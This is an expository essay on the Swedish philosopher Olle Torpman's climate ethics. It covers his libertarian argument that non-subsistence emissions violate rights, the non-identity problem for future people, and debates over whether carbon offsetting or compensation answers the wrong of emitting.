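# Olle Torpman's climate ethics: offsetting, compensation and harm to future people

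## Torpman's writings on climate ethics and the concepts they use

Olle Torpman is a Swedish moral philosopher who works on climate ethics, which asks who may emit greenhouse gases, how much, and who should bear the burdens of the resulting warming. He received his doctorate in practical philosophy from Stockholm University in May 2016 with the dissertation *Libertarianism and Climate Change*. He was an assistant professor at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences from 2018 to 2021, then joined the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in Stockholm, where he is now an associate professor. His IFFS profile also lists a textbook on environmental ethics and a period as an expert on Miljömålsberedningen, the Swedish parliamentary committee on environmental objectives. Outside climate ethics, he has written on moral uncertainty, or how to act when one does not know which moral theory is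 correct.

In much of his climate work, Torpman takes a moral theory or principle, spells out its premises, and works out what it would require of people who emit. In the dissertation the theory is libertarianism, which here means the moral theory that an act is wrong only if it violates someone's negative rights (rights not to be interfered with). He came to it rather late, through a graduate course in Lund in 2013. He chose it because philosophers had seldom applied it to the climate, and those who did mostly took it to recommend business as usual. Torpman concluded instead that a consistent libertarian has to cut emissions a good deal.

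Torpman is not a libertarian, or at least not a straightforward one. In the last chapter he suggests that the libertarian principle is at best one principle among several. He also suspects that nobody has a duty to do something that makes no difference to anyone's well-being, which is hard to reconcile with the strict duties he has just derived for individual emitters. So his argument is that emissions violate rights if libertarianism is true.

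### The climate writings by date

PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their publications, lists Torpman's work up to 2022. The list below includes his writings on climate and the environment from that directory, along with some later ones.

- 2014: a review of John Broome's *Climate Matters*, a 2012 book on what governments and private people ought to do about climate change. Broome suggests offsetting as a way for individuals to answer for their emissions, and Torpman takes up that suggestion in his dissertation.
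- 2016: the dissertation. What does libertarianism require of people who emit, of people who use up forests and fossil fuels, and of governments? It has separate chapters on risk, self-defence, collective wrongdoing, and the claims of past and future generations.
- 2018: *The Baltic Sea problem* (2018), a short guest article. What do the countries around the Baltic need if they are to agree on a remedy for its pollution? More ethics in the debate, he thinks.
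- 2019: *The Case for Emissions Egalitarianism*. How should people divide the emissions that the atmosphere can still absorb?
- 2020: *Isolationism and the Equal per Capita View*. Is it a mistake to give everyone an equal share of emissions permits without looking at poverty, development and other questions of justice?
- 2021: *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility*. Can one person's emissions violate rights even if they harm nobody?
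- 2021: *Reproductive Timing and Climate Change*. Does it matter for the climate when people have children, as well as how many they have? A review article on the ethics of population policies came out the same year.
- 2022: *Consumption-Based Emissions Accounting and Historical Emissions*, followed by *Replies to "Can Consumption-Based Emissions Accounting Solve the Problem of Historical Emissions?"* (2022). Who among the living has a duty to put right the emissions of people who are dead?
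- 2024: *Transferred Outcome Responsibility and Climate Change*, a paper he presented at Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2024). What makes the results of an act count as a given agent's, apart from causation and blame, and can that responsibility pass to someone else?
- 2025: *En konservativ etik?* (2025), or "A conservative ethics?". Which values and principles make up conservatism, considered as a moral theory?

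Unlike the other writings, the 2025 article does not discuss climate change. It is part of *Conservative climate justice for a sustainable transformation*, a larger IFFS project that Torpman leads and that runs from 2024 to 2028. The project group is studying what conservative principles are, which climate policies they support, and how people of different political views receive those policies. In the article, Torpman addresses the first question. He concludes that on a conservative ethics an act is permissible if and only if it preserves the traditions, lives, order, stability and nature of one's own nation, or of other nations with similar values.

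When Torpman asks in the article whom conservatives should protect, he considers only how far their concern extends across borders and whether it includes animals and ecosystems, not how far it extends in time. He therefore leaves out future people, even though conservatives, as he describes them, care about continuity and about looking after what their ancestors left them, which seems like a promising start for duties to descendants.

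### Offsetting and compensation

Torpman uses "offsetting" to mean making sure that for every unit of greenhouse gas one adds to the atmosphere, one also subtracts a unit. One can do this by helping other people emit less, for instance by investing in wind farms or solar panels, or by helping nature take up more, for instance by planting trees or storing carbon underground. "Compensating" means giving something to a person one has wronged or harmed to make up for the loss. Torpman borrows a test from the philosopher Peter Railton for how much compensation is due. It should be large enough that the victim would have been indifferent, beforehand, between escaping the harm and suffering it with the compensation.

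Suppose Karin and Erik each emit a tonne of carbon dioxide a year by driving. Karin pays a company to take a tonne out of the air and store it. If the company does this promptly, the atmosphere holds about as much carbon dioxide as if she hadn't driven, and the risk of floods is no higher. She compensates nobody, because the purpose of removing the carbon dioxide is to avoid creating victims. Erik leaves his tonne in the air and sends money to a family whose house a flood has ruined. The family can rebuild, but his tonne keeps warming the planet and the next flood is no less likely.

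The two drivers can also fail in different ways. Karin offsets nothing if her trees burn down or if someone would have planted them anyway. Erik compensates nobody if he picks a family that his emissions did not affect, and he compensates too little if the money does not cover the loss.

The distinction is easy to lose in Swedish, where the ordinary word for offsetting is *klimatkompensation*, literally "climate compensation", and the verb is *klimatkompensera*. Torpman uses this verb and the plain *kompensera* within a few lines of each other in the Swedish summary of his dissertation. He denies that people who make luxury emissions (those beyond what basic needs require) compensate others in a way that would entitle them to continue. He then says that the only alternative to giving up such emissions is to *klimatkompensera* for them in full. A word-for-word translation would make him seem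 to reject compensation and then recommend it. He is recommending Karin's payment after ruling out Erik's, at least as things stand.

The machine-translated English version of Utvecklingsmagasinet's *Researcher* (2021), an interview with Eva Lövbrand of Linköping University, has this fault. An English reader could take its headline, "Climate compensation is not enough", to be about money for the victims of climate change. In the fact box beside the interview, the term means paying for an activity that reduces emissions by the corresponding amount. Lövbrand is criticising offsetting, on the grounds that rich countries also have to cut their own emissions drastically.

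Torpman remarks that offsetting is, in economists' terms, a way of internalising an externality, so that the emitter pays all the social costs of what he does. This is a little misleading, because a flooded family bears a social cost and Karin pays them nothing. She pays to prevent such costs, and the price may be much lower than the costs themselves. Her payment prevents them only if the carbon is removed in time. If her trees need forty years to absorb the tonne, planting more trees cannot repair the damage it does in the meantime. That delay is important in Torpman's own assessment of offsetting.

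Some projects look like both offsetting and compensation. Utvecklingsmagasinet describes an offset programme in Nepal that equips homes with more efficient stoves, which also creates jobs and slows deforestation. The households benefit, but this counts as compensation, in the sense used here, only if the emissions in question affected them and the stove makes up for what they lost. Otherwise, the benefit is a welcome side effect of the offset.

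The distinction matters morally because offsetting, unlike compensation, is meant to prevent any net contribution to climate change. According to *Climate Ethics*, a philosopher's research page at Bar-Ilan University, people who fund the removal of as much gas as they emit make a net-zero contribution. The philosopher disagrees with those who infer that emitting and offsetting is morally the same as not emitting, a claim this report calls the moral equivalence thesis. The parallel claim about compensation has little appeal, since paying for a broken window doesn't change the fact that one broke it.

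Torpman's discussion of offsetting is short for its importance. It takes up about two pages near the end of chapter 3 of the dissertation, where he asks whether anything could justify luxury emissions and considers Broome's suggestion as the last possible justification. The Swedish summary repeats the conclusion, and a line in chapter 7 refers back to it. He discusses offsetting again in the 2021 article on individual responsibility, where he adds a reply to an objection about people who offset their emissions down to zero. He writes somewhat more about compensation, just before offsetting in chapter 3 and again in chapter 7, where the people concerned are either not yet born or already dead.

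Other sources add little about Torpman's view of offsetting. No title on PhilPeople's list is about offsetting, and the article on conservatism does not mention it. Uppsala University's *New episode of Filosofisk podcast on climate ethics* announced a conversation between Torpman and the political scientist Göran Duus-Otterström, but gave no topic narrower than climate ethics. The IFFS profile mentions the textbook without a title or a summary. Neither notice shows whether he has said more about offsetting. His documented view is therefore about what libertarians should think of it. He does not work out what a utilitarian, for example, should think in either the dissertation or the 2021 article.

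### The non-identity problem

Much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on people who do not exist yet. This raises the non-identity problem, which Torpman takes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 work. If a policy changes who is born, it seems to make none of those later people worse off than they would have been.

Suppose a country must choose between running its coal plants for another fifty years and closing them within ten. The choice affects where there are jobs, which towns grow, what people can afford and how they travel, and therefore who meets whom and when couples conceive. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so a child conceived even a month later would have been somebody else. After a few generations, the people living under the coal policy would largely be different people from those who would have lived under the early closure.

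Suppose Maja is born under the coal policy in 2150. Her summers are dangerously hot and her town floods, but she is glad to be alive. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the policy did not harm her, although it is natural to say that it did. Had the country closed its plants early, she would never have existed. The same is true of everyone else who owes their existence to the policy and has a life worth living.

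The premise about who gets born is more plausible than it may seem. Torpman illustrates it with his own family. His grandparents would almost certainly never have met without the car, or if it had come to Sweden later. His parents would probably not have met if Stockholm had built its subway at another time. A national energy policy surely affects people's lives at least as much as a subway does.

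Parfit's own example has the same structure. A community chooses between Depletion (using up its resources) and Conservation. Depletion gives people a slightly higher quality of life for two centuries and a much lower one for many centuries after that. Few would conclude that Depletion is therefore fine, and the puzzle does not imply that it is. But it is hard to say whom the choice wrongs, and this is hardest for theories such as libertarianism, on which every wrong must be a wrong to some particular person.

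The problem also raises doubts about compensation. Under Railton's test, the victim compares two versions of their life, one without the harm and one with the harm and the payment. Maja has no life without the harm to use in this comparison. If she is glad to exist, it is hard to see what loss a payment would make good. Torpman notices the connection when he remarks that compensation is by nature aimed at particular people, and that most of those who will suffer from climate change would not exist if its causes were removed.

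Torpman argues that libertarians do not easily avoid the non-identity problem, even though their theory allows for wrongs without harm. Emissions can intrude on someone's body or property, which libertarians call a boundary-crossing, without leaving the person any worse off. But a boundary-crossing wrongs a person only when it happens without their consent. Torpman argues that someone who is content with her life cannot reasonably object to the choices that brought her into existence, even if their effects later cross her boundaries. He counts her as having consented to those choices, and holds that any protest she makes has no force.

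## Whether emissions wrong people who are not yet born

One commuter's drive to work probably harms nobody in any way they could notice. Torpman (2021), in *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility*, argues that it can wrong people anyway, if libertarianism is true. His argument, which reworks chapters 2 and 3 of the dissertation, has six premises:

1. An act is permissible if and only if it violates nobody's rights. Libertarians call this the non-aggression principle.
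2. An act violates someone's rights if it crosses her boundary without her consent and nothing justifies the crossing.
3. Any physical effect that one agent has on another's body or property crosses a boundary, however small the effect and whether or not it does harm.
4. One person's emissions have such effects on other people.
5. Everyone implicitly consents to subsistence emissions (those a person cannot avoid if they are to live), but not everyone consents to the rest.
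6. Nothing else justifies the rest, unless the emitter offsets them.

It follows that non-subsistence emissions violate rights unless the emitter offsets them. Torpman takes the first two premises from the libertarian literature and does not defend them. He deals with most of the sixth quickly by arguing that people can avoid non-subsistence emissions, do not produce them to prevent a catastrophe or defend their rights, and can by now foresee the effects. Most of the difficulty lies in the third and fifth premises.

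### Whether a minute effect crosses a boundary

Torpman could have tried to show that each person's emissions do harm. John Broome estimates that a year's emissions by one person in a rich country shorten people's lives by a few days in total, but this loss is spread over billions of people, each of whom loses a fraction of a second. Libertarians recognise only wrongs to particular people, and no particular person loses several days. Torpman adds in the article that a minuscule harm is still a harm, so the crossing follows if Broome is right, but he prefers not to rely on this.

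In the dissertation, Torpman gives three other grounds for the fourth premise. First, one person's emissions warm the planet by about half a billionth of a degree. Second, burning fuel also releases pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which affect people more directly. Third, the greenhouse gas molecules themselves spread quickly and touch other people and their property. He claims that temperature rises exponentially with the amount of greenhouse gas. This is wrong, since each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, but his argument only requires that each tonne add some warming.

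The first ground seems the best of the three. A good enough exhaust filter would eliminate the second. The third has little to do with the climate, since a molecule touches people whether or not it warms them. Torpman accepts this and says his conclusion would stand even if humans were not causing climate change. Warming would then matter only because it motivates people to withhold consent. This makes the argument hard to refute with climate science, but also suggests that it misses what is bad about emissions.

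Could a libertarian draw the boundaries less tightly? Torpman considers three ways of doing so:

- Murray Rothbard held that gases people cannot detect with their senses are not aggression, because they do not interfere with anyone's use of their property. Torpman objects that molesting someone who sleeps through it would then cross no boundary, and neither would exposing people to radiation.
- Eric Mack leaves "elbow room" for minor intrusions that are neither malicious nor wanton, as people could otherwise do almost nothing with what they own. Torpman replies that if he accidentally scratches your car while walking his dog, he has still crossed your boundary, even if he has done nothing wrong.
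- On a third view, an act crosses a boundary only if it removes some option the owner would otherwise have had. But someone who borrows your car without permission and returns it before you notice may have removed no option, and he has still used what is yours.

Torpman also argues against Mack with a story about a bank. A software bug takes a millionth of a dollar from your account whenever I log in to mine more than once a week. I know this and could easily stop, but I am too lazy. Torpman thinks that I obviously cross your boundary. He may be right, but the example is less like emissions than it seems, because I take something that you own and could count, whereas warming a molecule of air takes nothing from you. Mack might also say that carrying on out of laziness, once I know, is close to wanton. The story does help show that when thousands of customers do the same and your savings begin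 to shrink, you have good reason to object to each login, although no single one matters to you.

Torpman holds that emissions can wrong people even if nobody can identify the victims. *The non-identity problem in climate ethics* (Nedevska, 2019) describes how Oakland and San Francisco sued BP and four other energy companies over the costs of global warming. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2018 because the cities had not linked the companies' activities in California to their harm. Warming would have continued without those activities. Unlike such lawsuits, Torpman's argument does not require this link. If each tonne of emissions warms the air slightly, it does so for everybody, and the emitter wrongs anyone who has not consented. He thinks anonymity matters only for compensation, because emitters who cannot tell whom they have wronged do not know whom to pay.

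### Breathing, candles and subsistence emissions

If a molecule from an exhaust pipe can cross a boundary, so can a molecule from someone's lungs or the light of a candle. Libertarians have long faced this worry. A writer for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argues that libertarians who fully followed their principles would campaign against all pollution and "damn the cost". The worry applies even to breathing, because the molecules reach other people, though they add almost nothing to warming since crops recently took their carbon from the air.

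Torpman agrees that breathing crosses boundaries but denies that it wrongs anyone, because he thinks people consent to it. On his account, someone who freely and knowingly does something implicitly consents to others doing the same. Everyone breathes and eats, so everyone consents to the emissions this involves. But a farmer who emits very little does not thereby consent to other people's flights. Torpman counts emissions over a year or a lifetime, so lighting a candle is fine as long as the person's total stays within what basic needs require. Elias Moser, in a chapter for the publisher E-IR, describes the argument as one about excessive emissions. This is accurate only because of the fifth premise, since the third applies to all emissions.

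Torpman presents the exception for subsistence emissions as a consequence of implicit consent, but it only partly follows, because people implicitly consent to whatever the lowest emitter emits, which may not match what anyone needs. He considers two cases, which he credits to the article's reviewers. In the first, someone is so poor that she lives below subsistence, so her conduct does not imply consent to emissions at the subsistence level. Torpman replies that people may emit what they cannot avoid emitting, whatever others consent to. In the second, someone lives decently and offsets all her emissions, so she consents to no net emissions at all. Torpman accepts that everyone else must then offset to zero if they can.

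A further problem is that Torpman requires consent to be voluntary and informed. Nobody chooses to breathe, and a farmer who has never heard of climate change doesn't know what her cooking fire does to the atmosphere. It is therefore doubtful that subsistence emissions express consent to anything. If they don't, the exception for them rests entirely on the claim that they are unavoidable.

Libertarians already discuss unavoidability as a justification, and it rests on the general principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so it is not an ad hoc addition. But it doesn't quite cover subsistence emissions. A person cannot emit nothing, but she can emit less than she needs for a decent life if she leaves some basic needs unmet. To excuse her subsistence emissions, the libertarian must hold that people may cross others' boundaries to stay alive. Torpman cites John Locke for a right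 to provide for one's subsistence. This is a sensible view, but such a right goes beyond a right not to be interfered with and does not follow from the non-aggression principle.

Torpman acknowledges this problem more openly in the dissertation than in the article. He calls it "a serious internal puzzle". Because the boundaries are so sensitive, one unreasonable person who explicitly objects to other people's breathing could make nearly everything wrong. A libertarian could make the boundaries less sensitive, but would then have to permit things she wants to forbid. She could instead limit what people may reasonably object to, but Torpman thinks the obvious way of doing this would mean giving up libertarianism as a complete moral theory.

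The consent premise also has an awkward consequence, which Torpman himself points out. If everyone became a heavy emitter, everyone would implicitly consent to everyone else's heavy emissions, and the wrong would disappear even as the climate got worse. He says libertarians would then need other reasons to condemn the emissions, such as the risks or the interests of future people.

### Whether future people have rights against present emitters

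Torpman leaves future people out of the 2021 article, as he says in its conclusion. He counts objections to emissions that people alive today make for the sake of their descendants, but only because the emissions also cross the objectors' own boundaries. In chapter 7 of the dissertation, he discusses what future people can claim for themselves.

Torpman thinks that an act today can violate the rights of someone who is not yet born. A person has no rights before she exists, but a libertarian can give moral standing to everyone who will actually exist at some time, and then the length of the delay is irrelevant. If someone dumps radioactive waste in the sea and a swimmer touches it thousands of years later, the dumping violated the swimmer's rights. Emissions are similar, because about a fifth of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for many millennia. This part of his view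 seems right, because the effects of the act intrude on the victim's body and property when she has them, even though the act itself was over before she was born.

The non-identity problem is harder, because it concerns people whose existence depends on the act. Nedevska, adapting an earlier version by David Boonin, breaks the problem into five premises. One is that an act that harms nobody wrongs nobody. Libertarians have good reason to reject that premise, because on their view an intruder wrongs the householder even if nobody ever notices. So one would expect a view based on boundary crossings to avoid the problem.

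Torpman thinks emissions mostly do not wrong people who are not yet born, because he counts people who are content with their lives as having consented to the choices behind their existence. This is difficult to reconcile with what he says about consent elsewhere. Maja, for example, who is born in 2150 under the coal policy, has not agreed to anything in words. If her country has stopped burning fossil fuels by then, she has not shown consent by doing anything comparable to running a coal plant either. She might have agreed if asked beforehand, but Torpman rejects such hypothetical consent when others use it to argue that the poor would accept high emissions if they were richer. For people alive today to be wronged, he requires only that they have not consented, so if Maja protests, she does more than he asks of them.

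Torpman's example of the swimmer suggests the same conclusion. Over thousands of years, almost any act will affect who is born, so the swimmer may well owe her existence to the dumping. Torpman says the dumping violated her rights, and he does not consider whether she is glad to be alive.

A better argument for his conclusion is that nobody could have given Maja a life without the crossings, and it is odd to say that she had a right to something nobody could have given her. But a libertarian right limits what other people may do, and the coal operators could have respected it by closing the plants, in which case Maja would never have existed and no crossing would have occurred. Torpman's premises therefore seem to imply that the crossing view protects future people better than he believes, though he does not draw this inference himself. The drawback is that nearly everyone alive today could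 then claim to have been wronged by the people who built the railways and factories to which they owe their existence.

In Torpman's view, the non-aggression principle protects only two groups of future people. The first is people whose identity doesn't depend on what we do now, such as those born soon and perhaps members of very isolated communities. The second is people whose lives are so bad that they are not worth living. It doesn't matter if these groups are small, because libertarianism holds that it is wrong to violate even one person's rights. The isolated communities are a weak example, however, because a changed climate means different weather, which over several generations will surely affect when people conceive.

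He also considers Broome's suggestion that one person's emissions are too small to alter the identities of most people for a long time, so those people can object to them. This would protect many more people, but Torpman thinks it gets the verdicts backwards. A Sunday drive might be wrong because its effects are small, while a nation's coal plants might be permissible because their effects are large enough to change who is born. He concludes that the moral standing of future people is unstable on libertarianism, and he counts this against the theory. Some versions of libertarianism also limit what people may take from nature, and a few of those limits protect whoever comes to exist, but that argument is separate from the one about crossings.

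### The fixed-identity argument

Some philosophers accept the non-identity problem but argue that it matters less than it seems. Tank (2022), in *Climate Change and Non-Identity*, holds that the problem makes a relatively minor difference to our duties, because emissions also affect people whose existence does not depend on our decisions about emissions. A girl born last year, for example, will be in her seventies near the end of the century. If governments let emissions continue, they make her worse off than she would have been, whether or not the non-identity problem can be solved. Torpman made a similar point six years earlier, at the end of the dissertation. He writes that children born today are present people who will also live in the future, and that taking present people into account is enough to support climate action.

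Corvino (2025), in *The burden-sharing implications of the fixed-identity argument in climate ethics*, accepts that this justifies a rapid transition away from fossil fuels and asks what it implies about who should pay. Many people think that the countries that polluted most in the past owe compensation to those that polluted little, which requires past emissions to have harmed someone alive now. But if those emissions helped determine who was born, anyone who accepts the non-identity problem must conclude that they harmed almost nobody now living. More than 70% of people alive today were conceived after 1980, and about a third of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry was already in the air by then.

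Even later emissions justify compensation only in part. If emissions had been cut rapidly from 1980 onwards, different people would have been born since 1990. The people actually born since then make up about half the world's population, and by this reasoning the failure to make those cuts did not harm them. The countries that polluted early are also not always the ones that pollute most now. The 27 countries of the European Union emitted more than six times as much as China before 1980, but in 2023 China emitted 8.4 tonnes per person and the EU 5.6.

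Corvino also considers whether people today could have inherited a claim, but he doubts it. On this argument, early emitters owed our grandparents compensation and failed to pay it, and we had worse childhoods as a result. Corvino replies that the early emitters did not know they owed anything, so one can hardly blame them for not paying, and that nobody can say how much of the loss passed from parents to children. He concludes that someone who relies on the fixed-identity argument has to share out the cost of past emissions on other grounds, such as ability to pay. Much of the cost would then move from the countries that emitted most to those that are richest now, and the two groups only partly overlap.

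Corvino's conclusion concerns views based on harm, and it would be more awkward for a libertarian who accepted Torpman's view of consent. If people who are glad to exist have consented to the emissions that led to their birth, those emissions did not wrong them, and nobody owes them compensation for them. But the libertarian can't appeal to ability to pay instead, since she doesn't think that being able to afford to help others creates a basic duty to do so. She would need another way to base duties on the past, and Torpman looks for one in the idea that people may hold wealth to which they have no right.

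On a harm-based view, accepting the non-identity problem weakens the duty but leaves much of it in place. Only damage to people whose identity is already settled counts, so the harm attributable to a tonne of carbon dioxide is smaller than the usual estimates of its social cost. Corvino notes that there are no firm figures for the difference. The balance between policies may also shift. Sea walls can protect people within a few years, whereas emissions cuts take decades to make much difference to the temperature, so someone who counts only existing people has more reason to favour sea walls.

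On Torpman's libertarian view, the duty not to make non-subsistence emissions holds even if people not yet born have no complaint. The duty does not depend on how much damage the emissions do, and every tonne crosses the boundaries of someone alive now who has not consented. But this is true only because greenhouse gases spread at once. Suppose a company buries waste in a container that will stay sealed for three hundred years and then leak. If everyone the waste reaches owes their existence to the company and is glad to be alive, then on Torpman's account of consent none of them has a complaint.

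## Whether offsetting or compensation answers the wrong

If Torpman is right, non-subsistence emissions violate rights unless the emitter offsets them. The case for that exception comes largely from Broome's *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (2012). He distinguishes duties of goodness, which require people to make the world better, from duties of justice, which they owe to particular people who have a right to them. He doesn't think goodness requires individuals to cut their emissions much. For a few hundred dollars a year, someone in a rich country could offset everything they emit, adding a day or two to other people's lives in total. A tuberculosis charity could use the same money to add years or decades to one life.

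Broome therefore bases the duty on justice. Emitters do serious harm, knowingly and mostly for their own benefit. They suffer little of the same harm in return, and they could easily stop. He concludes that everyone should bring their emissions to zero or make restitution to the people they harm.

Nobody could pay restitution to every victim of their emissions, because the victims are a large part of the world's population over a long period, and nobody knows how much to pay. Broome does cite figures from the economist William Nordhaus that make restitution look cheap, since $7.40 invested at 5.5% would cover the harm done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. An offsetter needs to know only how much gas she has emitted. If she removes a unit for every unit she adds, she doesn't warm the planet, so she harms nobody through the climate. Greenpeace has objected that no offset can stop a tonne from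 changing the climate once it is in the air. Broome replies that if another tonne is removed at the same time, the climate does not change, so the first tonne has not changed it.

Whether offsetting answers the wrong depends largely on whether it happens "at the same time" as the emissions. Torpman, who reviewed Broome's *Climate Matters* for *Theoria* in 2014, objects in his 2016 dissertation that planes emit immediately but offsets take time, so the offset does not reach the same people as the emissions. He repeats the objection in the 2021 article.

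### A flight that emits two tonnes

Suppose Karin flies to Florida and back. Luke Elson, a philosopher at the University of Reading, describes such a trip in *How a moral philosopher justifies his carbon footprint* (The Conversation). Elson's seat accounted for about two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and he paid £13 to offset it. Broome estimates that 800 tonnes, roughly what a person in a rich country emits in a lifetime, warms the planet by half a billionth of a degree, so Karin's flight adds about a trillionth. By Broome's estimate of how far emissions shorten lives, her flight takes roughly five to ten hours of life in total from other people.

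In the first case, Karin pays a company to take two tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air as she flies and store it permanently. Leaving aside vapour trails, which also warm the planet, the total warming is the same as if she had stayed at home. Nobody is more likely to lose a house to a flood or die in a heatwave because of her flight.

In the second case, she plants trees that absorb the two tonnes over twenty years. If they grow steadily, the air holds one extra tonne on average during that time. The planet is slightly warmer in the meantime and for a while afterwards, because the oceans release heat slowly. The temperature then returns to about where it would have been, as long as the trees survive. The people who may suffer are those alive in the next few decades. Each of them faces a slightly higher risk than if Karin had stayed at home, and nobody faces a lower one. She could plant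 more trees to shorten the delay, or let them absorb a third tonne to make later generations slightly safer, but neither would do much for someone who dies in a heatwave in the second year.

Immediate offsets cost more than delayed ones. According to Baras, in *Carbon Offsetting*, Lufthansa has offered customers an immediate reduction for €770 a tonne and one that takes place ten years later for €20 a tonne. For two tonnes, Karin would pay €1,540 for the immediate reduction or €40 for the later one.

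In a 2019 paper, Broome argues that the weather is chaotic, so even small changes in the amount of greenhouse gas will eventually change when and where storms and droughts occur. No real offset matches the emissions exactly in time and quantity, so even a very prompt one will probably expose some people to a storm that would have missed them, and spare others. But nobody can tell beforehand who these people will be, and nobody's risk has gone up. Whether offsetting works therefore depends partly on whether emitters owe people protection from harm or only from risk.

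### Whether emitting and offsetting is as good as not emitting

Baras, a philosopher at Bar-Ilan, rejects the moral equivalence thesis. He treats it as the conclusion of an argument with two premises, and he denies both. The first is that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting. The second is that, other things being equal, the net result is what matters morally with emissions. He notes that Broome makes a slightly weaker claim than the thesis, namely that the offsetter does no injustice.

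The first premise is hard to defend for offsets that keep carbon in trees. Fossil carbon would have stayed underground for another 100 to 200 million years on average, while most of the carbon in a tree returns to the air within about a hundred years. Broome recognises this problem with planting trees and says that someone would have to replant the forest for ever. Baras points out that the problem also affects the efficient cooking stoves Broome recommends, because they save carbon by leaving wood unburnt.

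There are other reasons to doubt that Karin's net result is zero. A wind farm that she helps to fund might have been built anyway, and if she pays to protect a forest, the loggers may move to the next one. Two tonnes is probably also too low, because it leaves out emissions from building aircraft and airports, and from any friends who decide to fly because she did. Baras accepts that Karin could in principle solve these problems by buying extra offsets, so they count more against paying only £13 than against offsetting itself. The delay is harder to fix, since extra offsets that take effect later do not help the people who bore the risk earlier.

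Baras's first objection to the second premise appeals to uncertainty. If Karin stays at home, she can be sure that she adds no gas by flying, whereas an offset may fail. He draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that some reasonable people are more cautious about risk than others, and that it is unfair to impose on the cautious a gamble that only bolder people would accept. An offset that cancels the flight's emissions on average would then not be enough. But Baras grants that Karin could deal with this too by buying more offsets.

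Baras also considers personal involvement. Suppose many people are secretly adding small amounts of a toxin to a water supply. You could add some and take the same amount out again, or you could leave the water alone. Baras thinks leaving it alone is significantly better, because adding toxin involves you in a harmful scheme. Most people would probably agree, but it is hard to know whether involvement is the reason. They may object because nobody has a good reason to add the toxin, whereas Karin may be visiting her family. If a factory made something useful and filtered out its toxin before anyone drank the water, few would object. Baras thinks emitting and offsetting is better than not emitting if it leaves significantly less gas in the air, and he has no clear intuitions when the difference is smaller. Personal involvement seems to give Karin at most a modest reason to stay at home.

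Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity defend offsetting by arguing more generally that if one act imposes too much risk on others and a second act removes as much risk, the two together are sometimes permissible. A drunk driver could not justify his driving by paying for another drunk's taxi across town, because the people on his own road would still be in more danger. Removing emissions immediately is different because it leaves each person's risk unchanged. Planting trees does not fully achieve this, because it lowers the risk too late for some of the people who bear it.

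Tyler John, Amanda Askell and Hayden Wilkinson doubt that any such defence can succeed in practice. Ordinary offsets, they argue, neither reverse the harm nor benefit the same group of people. Anyone who still thinks that offsetting makes emissions permissible must therefore either allow people to offset any wrong, including murder, or draw an implausibly sharp line between the wrongs that people can offset and those they cannot. Broome can reply that a murderer who prevents another murder still leaves someone dead, whereas Karin, in the first of her two cases, leaves nobody worse off, at least in terms of risk. That line is not arbitrary. But the trees do add some risk, even if the difference is only a trillionth of a degree, so anyone who wants to permit them has to say how much extra risk is too little to matter.

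### Whether the money should go elsewhere

Broome's comparison with tuberculosis can also count against offsetting. Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, estimates that offsetting a lifetime's emissions adds at most seven years to other people's lives in total. The same money given to a malaria charity would save at least one child in expectation. Broome can answer that justice comes first, but only if offsetting fulfils a duty to the particular people whom the emissions put at risk. Stefánsson uses the point about chaotic weather to argue that it doesn't. Karin will harm some people and spare others even if she offsets, so she might as well give her money to whoever can do the most good with it.

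*Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good*, a reply to Stefánsson, distinguishes general from specific duties not to harm people or put them at risk. Offsetting may prevent some of the risks an emitter imposes but not others. If it fulfils some of her specific duties, she has a stronger moral reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity. The argument fits the case of the trees fairly well, because someone born forty years from now will face about the same risk as if Karin had stayed at home, so she has done what she owed him. A donation to a malaria charity would do nothing for him. It is less clear that such duties outweigh a child's life, which Stefánsson thinks is at stake over a lifetime.

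Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, accepts that offsets probably shift climate harms, but argues that this need not be unjust and that we cannot avoid it anyway. Baras makes a similar point against people who compare offsetting to committing one theft and preventing another. A thief could have stolen nothing, but if tiny changes in the air rearrange the weather, even someone who emits nothing and plants trees will harm some people and spare others. This seems a good reply to the charge that Karin moves harm from one person to another, because she would also have done that by staying at home.

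It does not answer the charge that she adds to the risk. Mintz-Woo (2024) argues in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* that the delay in offsetting can increase the risks, and that refraining from emitting is a defensible default anyway. The first point is an objection to offsetting by planting trees, but not to removing the carbon immediately. The second is harder to assess because, on Broome's view, no course of action leaves everyone's weather unchanged. Perhaps Mintz-Woo means that people need to justify taking a risk but not refraining from one.

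### What Torpman's premises imply

For Torpman's libertarian, Karin can act wrongly even if she harms nobody, because the wrong consists in crossing people's boundaries without their consent. Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, discussed a policy of "cross and compensate", under which people may cross others' boundaries as long as they pay for it later. Torpman rejects this policy, arguing that people have a right to compensation only because they have a more basic right to control what is theirs, and that the right to compensation applies once somebody has infringed the basic one. So Karin owes payment afterwards because she has done wrong, and paying doesn't give her permission to cross.

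Torpman does allow that paying people beforehand for their consent can work. If Karin persuaded everyone who emits only at the subsistence level to accept her flight in return for money, she would wrong none of them, but she would need a separate agreement with each person. Paying afterwards has the further problem that no payment makes up for a death.

Torpman's view of offsetting is less settled. He says that, because of the delay, it cannot ensure that emissions cross nobody's boundaries. Yet he also treats it as an alternative to giving up non-subsistence emissions, because people withhold consent on account of climate change and offsetting may remove that motive. In the dissertation, he adds that this does not guarantee that they would consent. He omits this caveat from the 2021 article and says in its abstract that offsetting would justify the emissions. On his own premises he needs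 the caveat, because hypothetical consent does not count, so removing people's reason to refuse is not enough to secure their consent.

Offsetting may have a bigger problem than the delay. In the dissertation, Torpman changes the bank story so that I pay back the millionth of a dollar immediately. He says I have still crossed your boundary, because I used your money without permission. Immediate removal seems similar, because unless the machine catches the exhaust before it reaches anyone, Karin has affected people and then put things right. Torpman does not apply the example to offsetting, but it seems to follow from his premises that even a perfect offset would remove the harm without removing the wrong of crossing the boundary.

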